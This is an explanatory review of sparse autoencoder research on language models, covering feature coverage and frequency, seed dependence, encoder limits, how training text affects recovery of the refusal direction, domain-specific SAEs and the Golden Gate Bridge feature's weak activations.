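By the same formula, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion alive features, 83 times as many as the largest dictionary had. If 65% of the features were dead, as in the largest dictionary, the new one would need nearly 2.9 billion in total.

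An SAE would also need more training text to learn features for rarer concepts. Templeton and colleagues consider the assumption that a concept must appear some fixed number of times in the training text before an SAE learns a feature for it. If that number were 1,000 (an invented figure), a concept that appears once in 12 million tokens would reach it after 12 billion tokens, and one that appears once in a billion tokens would reach it after a trillion. Training compute grows with the number of features multiplied by the amount of text, so 83 times as many features and 83 times as much text would take about 7,000 times as much compute.

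More features and more text seem to bring in rarer concepts at a predictable rate, but the computing power required rises very quickly. Templeton and colleagues thought they had probably found orders of magnitude fewer features than Claude 3 Sonnet contains. They wrote that finding all the features in every layer with their methods would take much more computing power than training the model did.

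### How far to trust the threshold

The study can't show whether a concept needs to be common in the SAE's training text or in the model's own to get a feature, because Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on text very similar to what Claude 3 Sonnet learned from. An element that was rare in one set of text was also rare in the other. The SAE might lack a feature for a rare element because its training text had too few examples, or because Claude never learned to represent the element distinctly. Separating these explanations requires training SAEs for the same model on different texts, which other researchers have since tried with web text and chat text.

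Comparing the dictionaries helps a little, because all three SAEs worked on activations from the same layer of the same model. If the largest has a feature for some rare fruit and the smallest doesn't, then the model represents that fruit and the smallest SAE missed it. When even the largest has no feature for a concept, the model may not represent it, or the SAE may have missed it. The evidence for a miss is stronger for the boroughs than for most concepts, because Claude's answers prove that it knows them. But they don't prove that it represents each borough along a single direction in the middle layer, the only layer the SAEs cover.

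A concept without its own feature may still be represented by a combination of other features. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and a feature for places in New York State could together specify New York City. Someone searching for a New York City feature would find none, although the reconstructed activation would still contain the city. The 60% figure therefore estimates the share of boroughs with a dedicated feature, and the share that the SAE preserves in some form could be higher.

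Whether a feature counts as matching a concept also depends on the rater, and a footnote in the paper shows how fine the judgement could be. A feature whose label mentioned mid-20th century physicists "such as Richard Feynman" did not count as a Feynman feature, but one whose label said "especially Richard Feynman" barely did. A labeller could easily write either phrase about the same feature, depending on which snippets it saw. Templeton and colleagues add that most cases were much clearer. According to the paper's list of contributions, one of its authors ran the analysis and the feature labelling, so the borderline cases probably depend on one person's reading.

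The coverage test therefore depends partly on how features are labelled. A dictionary could have a good feature for a borough and fail the test because Claude labelled the feature "areas of east London". It could also pass with a feature that fires on the one prompt used but misses most other mentions of the borough. The paper tests specificity separately, on four hand-picked features, and reports that sensitivity was harder to measure.

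Labelling errors could produce some of the link with frequency. Text samples contain few examples of a rare concept, so the labeller has less evidence and is more likely to give a vague label. But labelling errors probably don't explain the whole result, because it's hard to see why they alone would make the threshold follow the number of alive features so closely.

### Splitting old features and adding new ones

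Some of the extra features in a larger dictionary divide a concept that a smaller dictionary already covered, rather than representing a rarer one, which researchers call feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues' smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven, each more specific than the original. Near the San Francisco features, the two larger dictionaries also had a group of features about earthquakes that had no counterpart in the smallest.

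In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) developed a way to distinguish the two kinds of addition. They used eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features, each trained on 300 million tokens of web text. They also used two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

Their method, SAE stitching, copies a feature from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures whether the smaller SAE rebuilds activations better. A lower error means the feature added missing information, while a higher error means the smaller SAE already had that information and now adds it twice. Suppose the invented dictionary that already has a French feature gets a second one. Both features fire at 2 on the French text, so the rebuilt activation is (4, 0) instead of (2, 0).

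Testing every combination of features would have taken too much computing, so Leask and colleagues compared each feature's direction with all the directions in the smaller SAE. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In GPT-2, features with a similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller SAE tended to reduce that SAE's error, and features above 0.7 tended to increase it. They called the first group novel features and the second reconstruction features. For Gemma they set the threshold at 0.4. They chose both thresholds by looking at the data, so the exact number of features in each group depends on their judgement.

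By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in the larger SAE were novel compared with those in the SAE half its size. The other 879 resembled features that the smaller SAE already had. Doubling the dictionary added 768 features but fewer than 768 new concepts, because the larger SAE used more features than the smaller one to represent the same concepts.

One of the novel features fired on the phrase "make sure". The most similar features in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to it. The two SAEs had these average squared errors on text with and without the feature:

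| SAE | Error when "make sure" feature is inactive | Error when it is active |
|---|---|---|
| 1,536 features | 2.23 | 2.52 |
| 768 features | 2.70 | 3.29 |

The smaller SAE was worse everywhere, but its disadvantage grew from 0.48 to 0.77 where the feature was active. The pattern was similar when averaged over all 657 novel features. This partly answers the New York City problem. If the smaller SAE had fully encoded "make sure" through a combination of other features, its error should not have risen so much on that text. At least some concepts without their own feature in a small dictionary are therefore missing from it, not just spread over several features.

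Doubling the number of features helped less as the autoencoder got larger. Going from 768 to 1,536 features reduced the average squared error by 0.50, while going from 49,152 to 98,304 reduced it by 0.07.

Some features in larger dictionaries also appear to combine concepts that smaller ones keep separate. Leask and colleagues illustrate why with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could have six features, one for each colour and each shape, and would need two to describe a blue square. A larger SAE could have nine, one for each combination, and would need only one. Because the sparsity penalty is lower when fewer features are active, training can produce the nine combined features, even though they contain no new information. The larger dictionary might then have a feature for blue squares but none for blue.

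To look for such combinations in GPT-2, they trained a second SAE, with 2,304 features, on the feature directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. They call the second SAE a meta-SAE. It broke the direction of a feature for Albert Einstein into parts with labels such as scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. To check these breakdowns, they gave GPT-4o-mini the labels of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the feature's own label from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The breakdowns were incomplete, since the meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions.

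Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, describe absorption, a related problem from earlier work. A general feature, such as one for words that start with L, can stop firing on "lion" when the dictionary also has a feature for that word. The general feature still exists and may still have the right label, but it is less sensitive.

Adding features fills real gaps, but it also changes the existing features. There may be no size at which the dictionary is complete, because each size divides the activations differently. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing one that suits the task. They studied only two small models and no very large SAEs, so their counts may not apply to dictionaries like the one for Claude.

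### The same text with a different random seed

An SAE starts training with random weights, which a computer generates from a number called the seed. If the activations contained one correct set of features and training reliably found it, SAEs trained with different seeds would learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training pairs of SAEs on the same model and text, in the same order, with different seeds.

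Features have no fixed order, so the researchers first had to match them. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best one-to-one pairing between two sets, once on the decoder directions and once on the rows of the encoder. They counted a feature as shared if both runs gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

When two SAEs with 32,768 features each were trained on a layer of Pythia 160M with different seeds but otherwise in the same way, 42% of their features had a close counterpart in the other SAE. In the same comparison for a layer of Llama 3 8B, using two SAEs with 131,000 features each, only 30% did.

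Many, but not all, of the unshared features were noisy or hard to describe. In one Pythia dictionary, a feature fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.865 on the detection test, well above the average of 0.72. The nearest available partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of 0.10 and a label about characters inside longer words. Someone looking for the citation feature in that dictionary, which was trained with a different seed, probably would not have found it.

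Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, for a total of nine, but the share of features without a counterpart fell only slowly. About 35% of the features in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Features that appeared in more of the SAEs had better-scoring labels on average. The features that fired most often were usually in all nine SAEs, and those that fired least often were usually in only one, although many features found in only one SAE fired more often than the shared ones.

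This fits reasonably well with the frequency threshold. A common concept gets a feature in nearly every training run, but whether a concept near the threshold gets one may depend on the seed. If so, another SAE trained like Templeton and colleagues' largest might also cover about 60% of London's boroughs, but not exactly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose did not test named concepts, so this is a guess.

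Their other comparisons give mixed evidence on whether a complete dictionary is possible. Larger dictionaries shared a smaller proportion of their features across seeds, so adding features made the result depend more on chance. Training for longer increased the proportion shared. SAEs with a ReLU encoder and a sparsity penalty also agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs did.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the amount of training text in more detail. For Pythia-160M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-8B, they trained SAEs with 16,384 or 65,536 features on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million. Reconstruction quality levelled off early, and even the SAEs trained on 5 million tokens were only modestly worse than those trained on 500 million. The SAEs trained on less text were also about as good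 for finding a single feature that matched a concept chosen in advance.

The features themselves kept changing, however. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma, this share of features matched the 500-million-token version by the same standard that Paulo and Belrose used:

| Training tokens | BatchTopK SAE | ReLU SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

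In one pair of features with moderate similarity, the feature from the SAE trained on less text was for medical topics, and the feature from the other SAE was for mathematical expressions and code.

These dictionaries are small, which may be why so little text was enough to find the chosen concepts. If Claude's threshold holds here, a dictionary with 16,384 alive features covers concepts that occur about once in 16,384 tokens, and 5 million tokens contain such a concept about 300 times. More text would probably add few concepts unless the dictionary also grew. Ghosh and colleagues also found that training on more text did not consistently reduce absorption, so more text doesn't reliably repair features that have lost part of their concept.

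Despite the low overlap between runs, each may still capture most of what the other finds. According to Ghosh and colleagues' summary, a June 2026 study by Gerasimov and others found that the features that change with the seed carry little information useful for rebuilding activations or predicting text, and that they fall within regions of activation space that stay the same from one run to the next. Two SAEs may therefore cover the same region but divide it differently. A concept may then have its own feature in one SAE but not the other, which matters to someone who needs one feature for one concept.

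### Concepts with the wrong shape

Frequency, size and seed all affect which directions an SAE finds. The encoder also imposes a limit, because it determines what sort of region in activation space a feature can respond to. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out these regions for three common designs in *Projecting Assumptions*.

A ReLU feature fires only on activations that lie on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU moves the boundary but keeps it flat. Both designs work well only for concepts that a flat boundary can separate from everything else.

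Suppose a model represents settlement size along one direction, with villages at 1, towns at 2 and cities at 3. A ReLU feature with its boundary at 1.5 fires on both towns and cities. A feature pointing the other way, with its boundary at 2.5, fires on both towns and villages. No single ReLU feature fires on towns alone, no matter how often towns appear in the text or how many features the dictionary has.

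A TopK SAE keeps only the k most active features for each input, so each feature is active in a wedge-shaped region. This suits concepts that differ in angle, but a fixed k doesn't suit concepts that need different numbers of features. Hindupur and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a model can represent truth along one dimension but needs two for the days of the week, which form a circle.

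The researchers tested both weaknesses on artificial data. In one experiment, the concepts were clusters of points in two dimensions. Some clusters were near the origin, where no straight line could separate them from the rest. The researchers used an F1 score to measure how well the best features matched each cluster. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if specificity and sensitivity are both high. ReLU and JumpReLU features scored 1 on a cluster that a line could separate and at most 0.5 on one that it could not. TopK features did not do well on either.

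In another experiment, five clusters varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. A TopK SAE accounted for 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the number of dimensions. The 6-dimensional cluster, for example, needed a k of 8. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs adjusted the number of active features to the cluster and mostly avoided this problem.

Hindupur and colleagues then built an SAE, SpaDE, whose features respond to points near a learned location instead of points on one side of a boundary. It scored 1 on both kinds of cluster in the first experiment. It also had the best single-concept features in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, where the concepts were parts of speech, and in a vision model, where they were ten classes of image. However, SpaDE also makes an assumption, that concepts lie apart from each other, and it can produce features that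 are too specialised.

*What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), a shorter summary of the work, claims that a feature will never fire for a concept whose shape doesn't suit the encoder. The experiments support a weaker claim, since ReLU features did fire on the awkward clusters, but also on the neighbouring ones. In a language model, such a feature would probably get a label broad enough to cover the neighbours, or a misleading one that named only some of them.

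None of these tests used a large language model trained on ordinary text, and each example in them belonged to only one concept. It is therefore unknown how many of the concepts in a model like Claude have an unsuitable shape. For those that do, more text and more features of the same type would not produce a single clean feature, though they might produce a group of features that together represent the concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes how this could work for concepts that form curves or surfaces. The directions of a fixed group of features would together span the whole shape. The dictionary could represent the days of the week this way, and someone who examined its features one at a time could still conclude that the concept was missing.

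## The refusal direction: web text compared with chat text

Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether a missing feature was due to the SAE's training text or to the model itself. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of training text more directly in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*. They trained two SAEs on the same small chat model, one with web text and one with chat logs. They then looked in both for the direction in activation space that leads the model to refuse harmful requests, which the model was already known to represent. One feature of the chat SAE matched that direction about as well as 32 features of the web SAE.

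### A direction known in advance

Developers train chat models to turn down some requests. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, traced this behaviour to one direction in each of the models they studied. The usual way to find it is to give the model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, record the activation at the last token before each reply, and subtract one average from the other:

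`r = mean(x for harmful requests) - mean(x for harmless requests)`

Individual requests also differ in topic, length and wording. If the two sets are otherwise similar, most of those differences cancel out in the averages, leaving what separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues steered along r in both directions and found that r was necessary and sufficient for refusal. Researchers still use the method. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) applies it to 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts.

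This makes refusal a better test of an SAE than London boroughs, which may not have had their own directions in the layer studied. The refusal direction is found without an SAE, in the same layer the SAE is trained on, so if the SAE can't express it, the problem is in the SAE.

The direction may still mix more than one concept, because the harmful requests are also the ones the model refuses. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) describes a second direction, for harmfulness. Steering along either direction could make Llama 3 refuse harmless instructions, but the two had opposite effects on a task designed to distinguish them. So an SAE that needed two or three features to represent the refusal direction would not necessarily be a poor one.

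### Two SAEs for one chat model

Kissane and colleagues trained both SAEs on the same middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, an Alibaba model with half a billion parameters. Both had 32,768 features, a ReLU encoder and identical settings. The training data for each was 400 million tokens of text. One SAE used the Pile, which is mostly web text, and the other used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations between people and various chatbots.

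Chat models process conversations in a fixed format, with special control tokens marking where each turn begins and ends. The researchers put both collections into this format, treating every Pile passage as a user message. The Pile SAE's training data therefore contained control tokens throughout, but seldom a harmful request just before them.

They first ran standard checks on 20 random examples from each collection. The last column of the table gives the share of the model's predictive performance that remains when rebuilt activations replace the real ones. A score of 0% means the rebuilt activations work no better than setting the activations to zero.

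| Trained on | Tested on | Active features per token | Variance explained | Performance recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | LMSYS | 57 | 81.2% | 96.2% |
| Pile | LMSYS | 75 | 75.4% | 95.1% |
| LMSYS | Pile | 71 | 74.2% | 93.7% |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 80.8% | 97.1% |

Each SAE did slightly better on the kind of text it was trained on. Judging by these figures, someone could reasonably use the Pile SAE on chats and expect it to explain about six percentage points less of the variance, with little other loss.

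### One feature against thirty-two

To test refusal specifically, Kissane and colleagues ran 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions through each SAE and recomputed the refusal direction from the reconstructed activations. The direction from the LMSYS SAE was much closer to the original in both angle and squared error.

They then asked how many features it took. The decoder's constant is the same for every activation, so it drops out when one average is subtracted from the other, and the rebuilt direction is a sum of feature directions:

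`r_hat = W_dec (mean f for harmful requests - mean f for harmless requests)`

The bracket holds one coefficient per feature, which is positive if the feature fires more strongly on harmful requests and negative if it fires more strongly on harmless ones. The researchers took the k features with the largest absolute coefficients and used linear regression to find the combination of their directions closest to the true refusal direction. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 features to approximate that direction better than a single feature from the LMSYS SAE.

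They also read the top-activating examples of the three most important features in each SAE, using about 4 million tokens of LMSYS chats:

| SAE | Coefficient | Where the feature fires |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | 1.55 | control tokens at the end of a harmful request, before a refusal |
| LMSYS | 0.92 | the same, often with sexual content |
| LMSYS | −0.79 | control tokens at the end of a harmless request |
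| Pile | 1.18 | control tokens, often at the end of the assistant's reply |
| Pile | 0.99 | line breaks and some control tokens, often in text about chemistry |
| Pile | −0.84 | control tokens at the end of a harmless request |

The researchers describe these readings as shallow and possibly flawed, but the difference is fairly clear. The Pile SAE has a feature for the end of a harmless request, but none of its top three features is for the end of a harmful one. The chemistry feature may be there because some harmful requests ask how to make dangerous substances. Someone who saw only its label would have no reason to connect it with refusal.

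The Pile SAE feature most closely aligned with the refusal direction fired on or near words such as "bomb" and "terrorists" wherever they appeared. Kissane and colleagues interpreted it as a feature for mentions of harm in general. In a steering test, the LMSYS SAE's most closely aligned feature affected refusals more than this feature did, and slightly more than the refusal direction itself.

The researchers suggest that the cause is frequency. Web text often mentions harmful things but seldom contains someone asking for help with them, so a small dictionary has a feature for the harmful things but not for the requests. This agrees with the threshold that Templeton and colleagues found, which would be about one mention in 33,000 tokens for a dictionary of this size. If frequency is the cause, a much larger SAE trained on the Pile might also have a clean refusal feature, but the researchers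 did not test one.

### Chat text or chat model

Kissane and colleagues trained two more SAEs on the base model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B before its chat training, which helped to separate the effect of the text from that of the model. One SAE used text from the Pile and the other used LMSYS, with the same tokens and formatting as before. The target was still the chat model's refusal direction.

The SAE trained on the base model with chat text reconstructed this direction better than the one trained on the chat model with the Pile. It also had a single feature closer to the direction than any in the other SAE. So using chat text mattered more than using the chat model. An SAE trained on the LMSYS instructions without the replies also did better than the Pile SAE on this and many of the other tests, although it was trained on only 100 million tokens. Examples of people making requests are apparently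 more important for training the SAE than examples of a chatbot refusing them.

Kissane and colleagues call their work an interim report and acknowledge its limits. They studied one very small model and one kind of SAE, and trained only one SAE on each collection. Using a single SAE matters for claims about individual features, because SAEs that differ only in their random seed can share fewer than half their features. A second Pile SAE might have had a better refusal feature, or a second LMSYS SAE a worse one. The seed seems less able to explain a gap of one feature versus more than 32, or why the same text gave better results across two models.

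### Later evidence from Gemma

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, report results that seem more favorable to web text. They studied the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google trained on the base model. These SAEs reconstructed the refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.86. Further training on LMSYS chats raised the similarity to 0.98, which Yeo and colleagues call "slightly higher fidelity".

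Raising the cosine from 0.86 to 0.98 cuts the share of the direction's squared length that the rebuilt version can't account for from 26% to 4%. The share it can account for is the square of the cosine, which rises from 74% to 96%. Still, an SAE that had never been trained on chats from this model preserved most of the refusal direction, so the information was not missing.

The cosine doesn't measure how many features the refusal direction is spread over. Before the Qwen experiments, Krzyzanowski had noticed that the direction was spread over many features in a Gemma Scope SAE for the same model. An SAE can therefore reconstruct the direction fairly well without having any feature that a person would label "refusal".

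Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, measured the spread on the same Gemma model with SAEs of their own, which had 65,536 features and a TopK encoder and came from 2 billion tokens of general text run through the base model. They picked the features that fired more on harmful requests than on harmless ones, once using the chat model's activations and once using the base model's. They then looked for the combination of the top k features that came closest to the chat model's refusal direction. The table gives the cosine similarity:

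| Number of features | Picked on the base model | Picked on the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 32 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

As with Qwen, an SAE trained on general text reconstructs the refusal direction poorly, even with 64 features. This test used a larger model, a different SAE design and twice as many features. Galichin and colleagues did not repeat it with an SAE trained on chats, so the evidence that training on chats helps still comes mainly from Qwen.

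They interpret the table differently. Only 5 of the 64 features appeared in both columns, and steering with the combination picked on the chat model affected refusals far more than steering with the other combination. In their view, chat training changes when existing features fire and does not create new ones. A feature that did not fire on harmful requests in the base model may do so in the chat model and help produce a refusal.

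They support this with comparisons of base and chat versions of six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. An SAE trained on a base model with general text left about 5 percentage points more of the variance unexplained on chat text than on general text, and another 2 to 3 points when the chat text was run through the chat model, so the text again mattered more than the model. For tokens on which the two versions of a model had clearly different activations, the SAE still captured part of the difference, but only 10% to 50% of the active features were the same for both versions.

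There is good evidence that existing features take on new roles, but weaker evidence that nothing new appears. The 64 features reach a cosine of 0.51 with the refusal direction, so they account for 26% of its squared length. The rest could come from hundreds of other existing features, or from something that only the chat model represents. An SAE trained only on the base model cannot learn a feature for something the base model doesn't represent, so the method could hardly have found one. Galichin and colleagues cite other work in which SAEs trained jointly on both versions of a model did find concepts specific to the chat version, such as apologies. They call their account "not exhaustive".

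Unlike the other models in these comparisons, the Qwen models showed very little loss from moving to chats or to the chat model. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in the base models' training data. They tested Qwen 2.5, but if the same was true of Qwen 1.5, its base model already handled chats much like a chat model, which would have made it easier for Kissane and colleagues' base-model SAE to find the refusal direction. The result might be weaker for a base model trained on few conversations.

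### Choosing text for a domain

If an SAE misses a concept because its training text rarely mentions it, researchers can add text about that concept. Kissane and colleagues cite Anthropic researchers who mixed synthetic text about biological weapons into an SAE's training text and got more features on the subject. This approach requires enough relevant text, and for a rare concept, a researcher may have only a handful of examples.

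Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, start from such a handful and search a large collection for similar passages. They tried three ways of searching:

- Keyword search (BM25) ranks passages by the words they share with the examples and gives more weight to unusual words.
- Dense retrieval turns passages and examples into vectors with a small language model and picks the passages whose vectors are closest.
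- TracIn re-ranks the results of either search by how much training on a passage should reduce the SAE's error on the examples.

They then continue training an existing general SAE on the selected text. In one experiment, they used 9,200 tokens of physics papers as examples to search a web collection, and found 13.9 million tokens for training an SAE with 16,384 features on Gemma 2B. All the specialised SAEs reconstructed activations on physics text better than one trained further on the whole collection. Dense retrieval beat keyword search, especially on physics text in an unfamiliar format, and adding TracIn to dense retrieval helped little. Training repeatedly on the original examples improved results on similar papers but worsened them on the unfamiliar format, which suggests that the SAE had learned the papers' layout as well as the physics.

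Even in a specialised text, some concepts are much rarer than others, and ordinary training minimises the average loss, which the common ones dominate. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also tried a tilted loss. If L_1 to L_N are the losses on N data points, it is:

`tilted loss = (1/t) × log( (e^(t L_1) + ... + e^(t L_N)) / N )`

The tilt t controls how much the worst cases count. Suppose three data points have a loss of 1 and a fourth, which contains a rare concept, has a loss of 5. The average loss is 2, while the tilted loss is 3.67 at t = 1 and 4.86 at t = 10, and it approaches 5 as t grows. At a high tilt, the SAE can lower this loss only by doing better on the rare concept.

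In the physics experiment, tilted training produced features that covered more of the rare words. The features also fired more broadly, so they caught more cases but identified each concept less precisely. Their automatic labels predicted new activations better than the general SAE's labels did, perhaps only because broad features are easier to describe. The labels of specialised SAEs trained with the ordinary loss were no better than the general SAE's.

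The most practical test used Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. Muhamed and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses. In the training examples, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. They then removed the gender-related SAE features that the classifier relied on, and tested the classifier on equal numbers of men and women in both jobs. The specialised SAEs had been trained on 8 million extra tokens, which were found using five biographies as examples.

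| Classifier | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| Edited with general SAEs | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| Edited with specialised SAEs | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| General SAEs, then retrained | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Specialised SAEs, then retrained | 93.4% | 89.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% |

The worst group is the one of the four (male professors, female nurses and so on) that the classifier labelled least accurately. The specialised SAEs raised accuracy on it by 12.5 percentage points, the study's headline result, but retraining the edited classifier reduced the advantage to half a point. The SAEs in this test used the ordinary loss, so tilting the loss did not contribute to the gain. The researchers also used the balanced data to choose which features to remove, and someone with such data could have trained on it directly. Domain text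 helped most when the dictionary was small. With the general SAEs cut to an eighth of their features, accuracy on the worst group was 48.6%, and specialised training raised it to 78.8%.

Domain text can be used to continue training a general SAE, to train a small SAE on that text alone, or to train a small SAE on the part of the activations that a general SAE fails to rebuild. The third method is meant to keep the small SAE from using features on verbs and punctuation. In a comparison on Gemma 2B, using school and college textbooks as domain text, the first two methods recovered slightly more of the model's predictive performance, while the third produced features that were rarer in web text and less like those of the general SAE. In a blind rating of features from the second and third methods, those from the third were also rated more specific to the subject.

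That comparison raises a doubt about the first method, the one Muhamed and colleagues used. The features hardly changed during the extra training. Their top-activating examples stayed the same, so a labeller would have given them the same labels. Muhamed and colleagues did find more rare physics words after such training, but they looked at the words that features promote in the model's output, which depend on the decoder. Small changes to the decoder could introduce new words without much change in when the features fire. An SAE can apparently get better at rebuilding a domain's activations without gaining features that a person would recognise as new.

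### Whether features belong to the model or the text

One objection to choosing text by domain is that features should describe the model, regardless of what text is run through it. On this view, a missing feature is only a gap in the SAE. It is more worrying if the SAE learns a feature because a concept is common in its training text, even though the model doesn't use that concept. Training the SAE on the language model's own training text wouldn't rule this out, because the model may not use every concept that is common there.

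Steering can test whether a particular feature is more than a pattern in the SAE's training text. The refusal feature of the LMSYS SAE, which was trained on chat logs, passed that test. But researchers steer only a few features, and a dictionary trained on specialised text may contain thousands that nobody has checked.

*FaithfulSAE* (2025) proposes training the SAE only on text that the model itself generates. For GPT-2 small, the comparison included SAEs trained on the Pile, two other web collections and a set of simple children's stories. The model's own text should suit it better, but that text also covers some subjects more often than others, so the SAE could still lack a feature for a concept that the model seldom writes about.

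Kissane and colleagues had hoped that researchers could train an SAE once and use it for any question about a model. Their main disappointment was that this now seemed much less likely. The alternatives they saw were to train extremely large SAEs on varied text or to adapt an SAE to each new domain using little compute.

### Training text of recent public SAEs

Most researchers use public SAEs instead of training their own, so the concepts they can look for depend largely on the text those SAEs were trained on. The big releases of 2025 and 2026 used different training text.

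Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. It covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with up to about a million features per SAE. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) report in *Gemma Scope 2* that they trained the base-model SAEs on text from the same distribution as Gemma 3's training text. For the chat models, they continued training these SAEs on chats, with user prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and a second public collection and replies written by Gemma. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* lists the greater focus on chat models among the main changes from the first release. Kissane and colleagues had suggested using the model's own replies. But because the chat SAEs start from the base ones, their features may have changed less than the new text would suggest.

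*Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes the Alibaba Qwen team's own collection of SAEs, which covers seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, six of them base models, with 32,000 to 128,000 features per SAE. The team trained the SAEs on a sample of Alibaba's private pretraining data. If the sample contains as much conversation as Galichin and colleagues believe Qwen's earlier data did, the SAEs may cover chat concepts fairly well, but outsiders can't check the data.

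In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the chat versions of three Qwen3 models, using text from FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. Pairing a chat model with web text had done worse in Kissane and colleagues' test, but He and colleagues still found a feature connected with refusal. When they strengthened it in the 4-billion-parameter model, refusals of unsafe prompts on one test set rose from 69% to 95%, and refusals of safe prompts rose from 3% to 52%. So an SAE trained on web text can have a feature that influences refusal. We don't know whether SAEs trained on chats would have a cleaner refusal feature for these models, because He and colleagues did not train any for comparison.

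## The Golden Gate Bridge feature: what the strongest examples leave out

Even if an SAE has a feature for a concept, that feature may also respond to other things. The best-known SAE feature is the one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues found it in their largest dictionary, and Anthropic briefly let the public talk to Golden Gate Claude, a version of the model steered with it. When the feature fires strongly, the text is almost always about the bridge. But most of its activations are weak, and those often occur on text that has little to do with the bridge.

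### Rating a thousand activations

The examples that Templeton and colleagues published for this feature come from the 20 texts on which it fires most strongly, and they all name the bridge. To find out whether weaker activations fit the label too, the researchers took about 1,000 of the feature's activations from the SAE's training text. They asked Claude 3 Opus, a larger model than Sonnet, to rate how well the label described the text behind each one:

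| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The label is irrelevant to the whole snippet |
| 1 | The label is related to the snippet, but only vaguely or not near the active token |
| 2 | The label is loosely related to the active token, or related to the text near it |
| 3 | The label cleanly identifies the active text |

*Scaling Monosemanticity* applies the same test to features for brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure, and reports checking some of the ratings by hand. It chose these three features and the Golden Gate Bridge feature because they were easy to interpret, and it warns that they are not typical of the dictionary.

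Opus rated the text that produced the strongest activations as highly consistent with the label, and its ratings fell as the activations weakened. At lower strengths, the bridge feature also fired on other San Francisco landmarks, on similar bridges and on monuments elsewhere. The transit feature fired weakly on mechanics' instructions about which holes to put parts through.

Templeton and colleagues list several possible reasons for this drift. Activation strength may represent the model's confidence that the concept is present. The concept may have central cases, such as the bridge, and marginal ones, such as Alcatraz. The SAE may have separated the model's concepts imperfectly, or overlapping directions may interfere, as when the cooking feature in the invented dictionary fired on chess. The label may also be slightly wrong.

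The right label depends on which of these is true. If the weak activations are marginal cases, "famous landmarks, above all the Golden Gate Bridge" would be a better label. If they come from interference, the narrow label is correct and the weak activations are errors. The ratings don't show which is true, because they record only whether the text fits the label the researchers had already chosen.

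### Most activations are weak

A chart of ratings at each activation strength can hide how common each strength is. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a LessWrong post by someone who had also trained SAEs, points out that weak activations far outnumber strong ones. By Opus's ratings, the text behind the median activation was irrelevant to the bridge. The post estimates from Anthropic's graph that under 10% of activations fit the label. This estimate is rough, but the true share would have to be more than five times higher for most activations to be about the bridge.

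How much this matters depends on how the feature is used. To make the model talk about the bridge, someone only needs a very high strength to have that effect. Using a feature as an alarm is harder. The post's example is a system that shuts down an AI when its "code error" feature fires. If most of that feature's activations have nothing to do with code errors, the system will keep shutting down the AI when there is no error. A higher threshold would prevent many of these false alarms, but it would also miss real errors that activate the feature only moderately.

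Templeton and colleagues had partly answered this objection in their paper. They didn't expect very weak activations to mean much, and had found that setting them to zero could improve specificity without making the reconstruction much worse. They also argued that specificity matters most for the largest activations, because these have the most influence on the model's behaviour.

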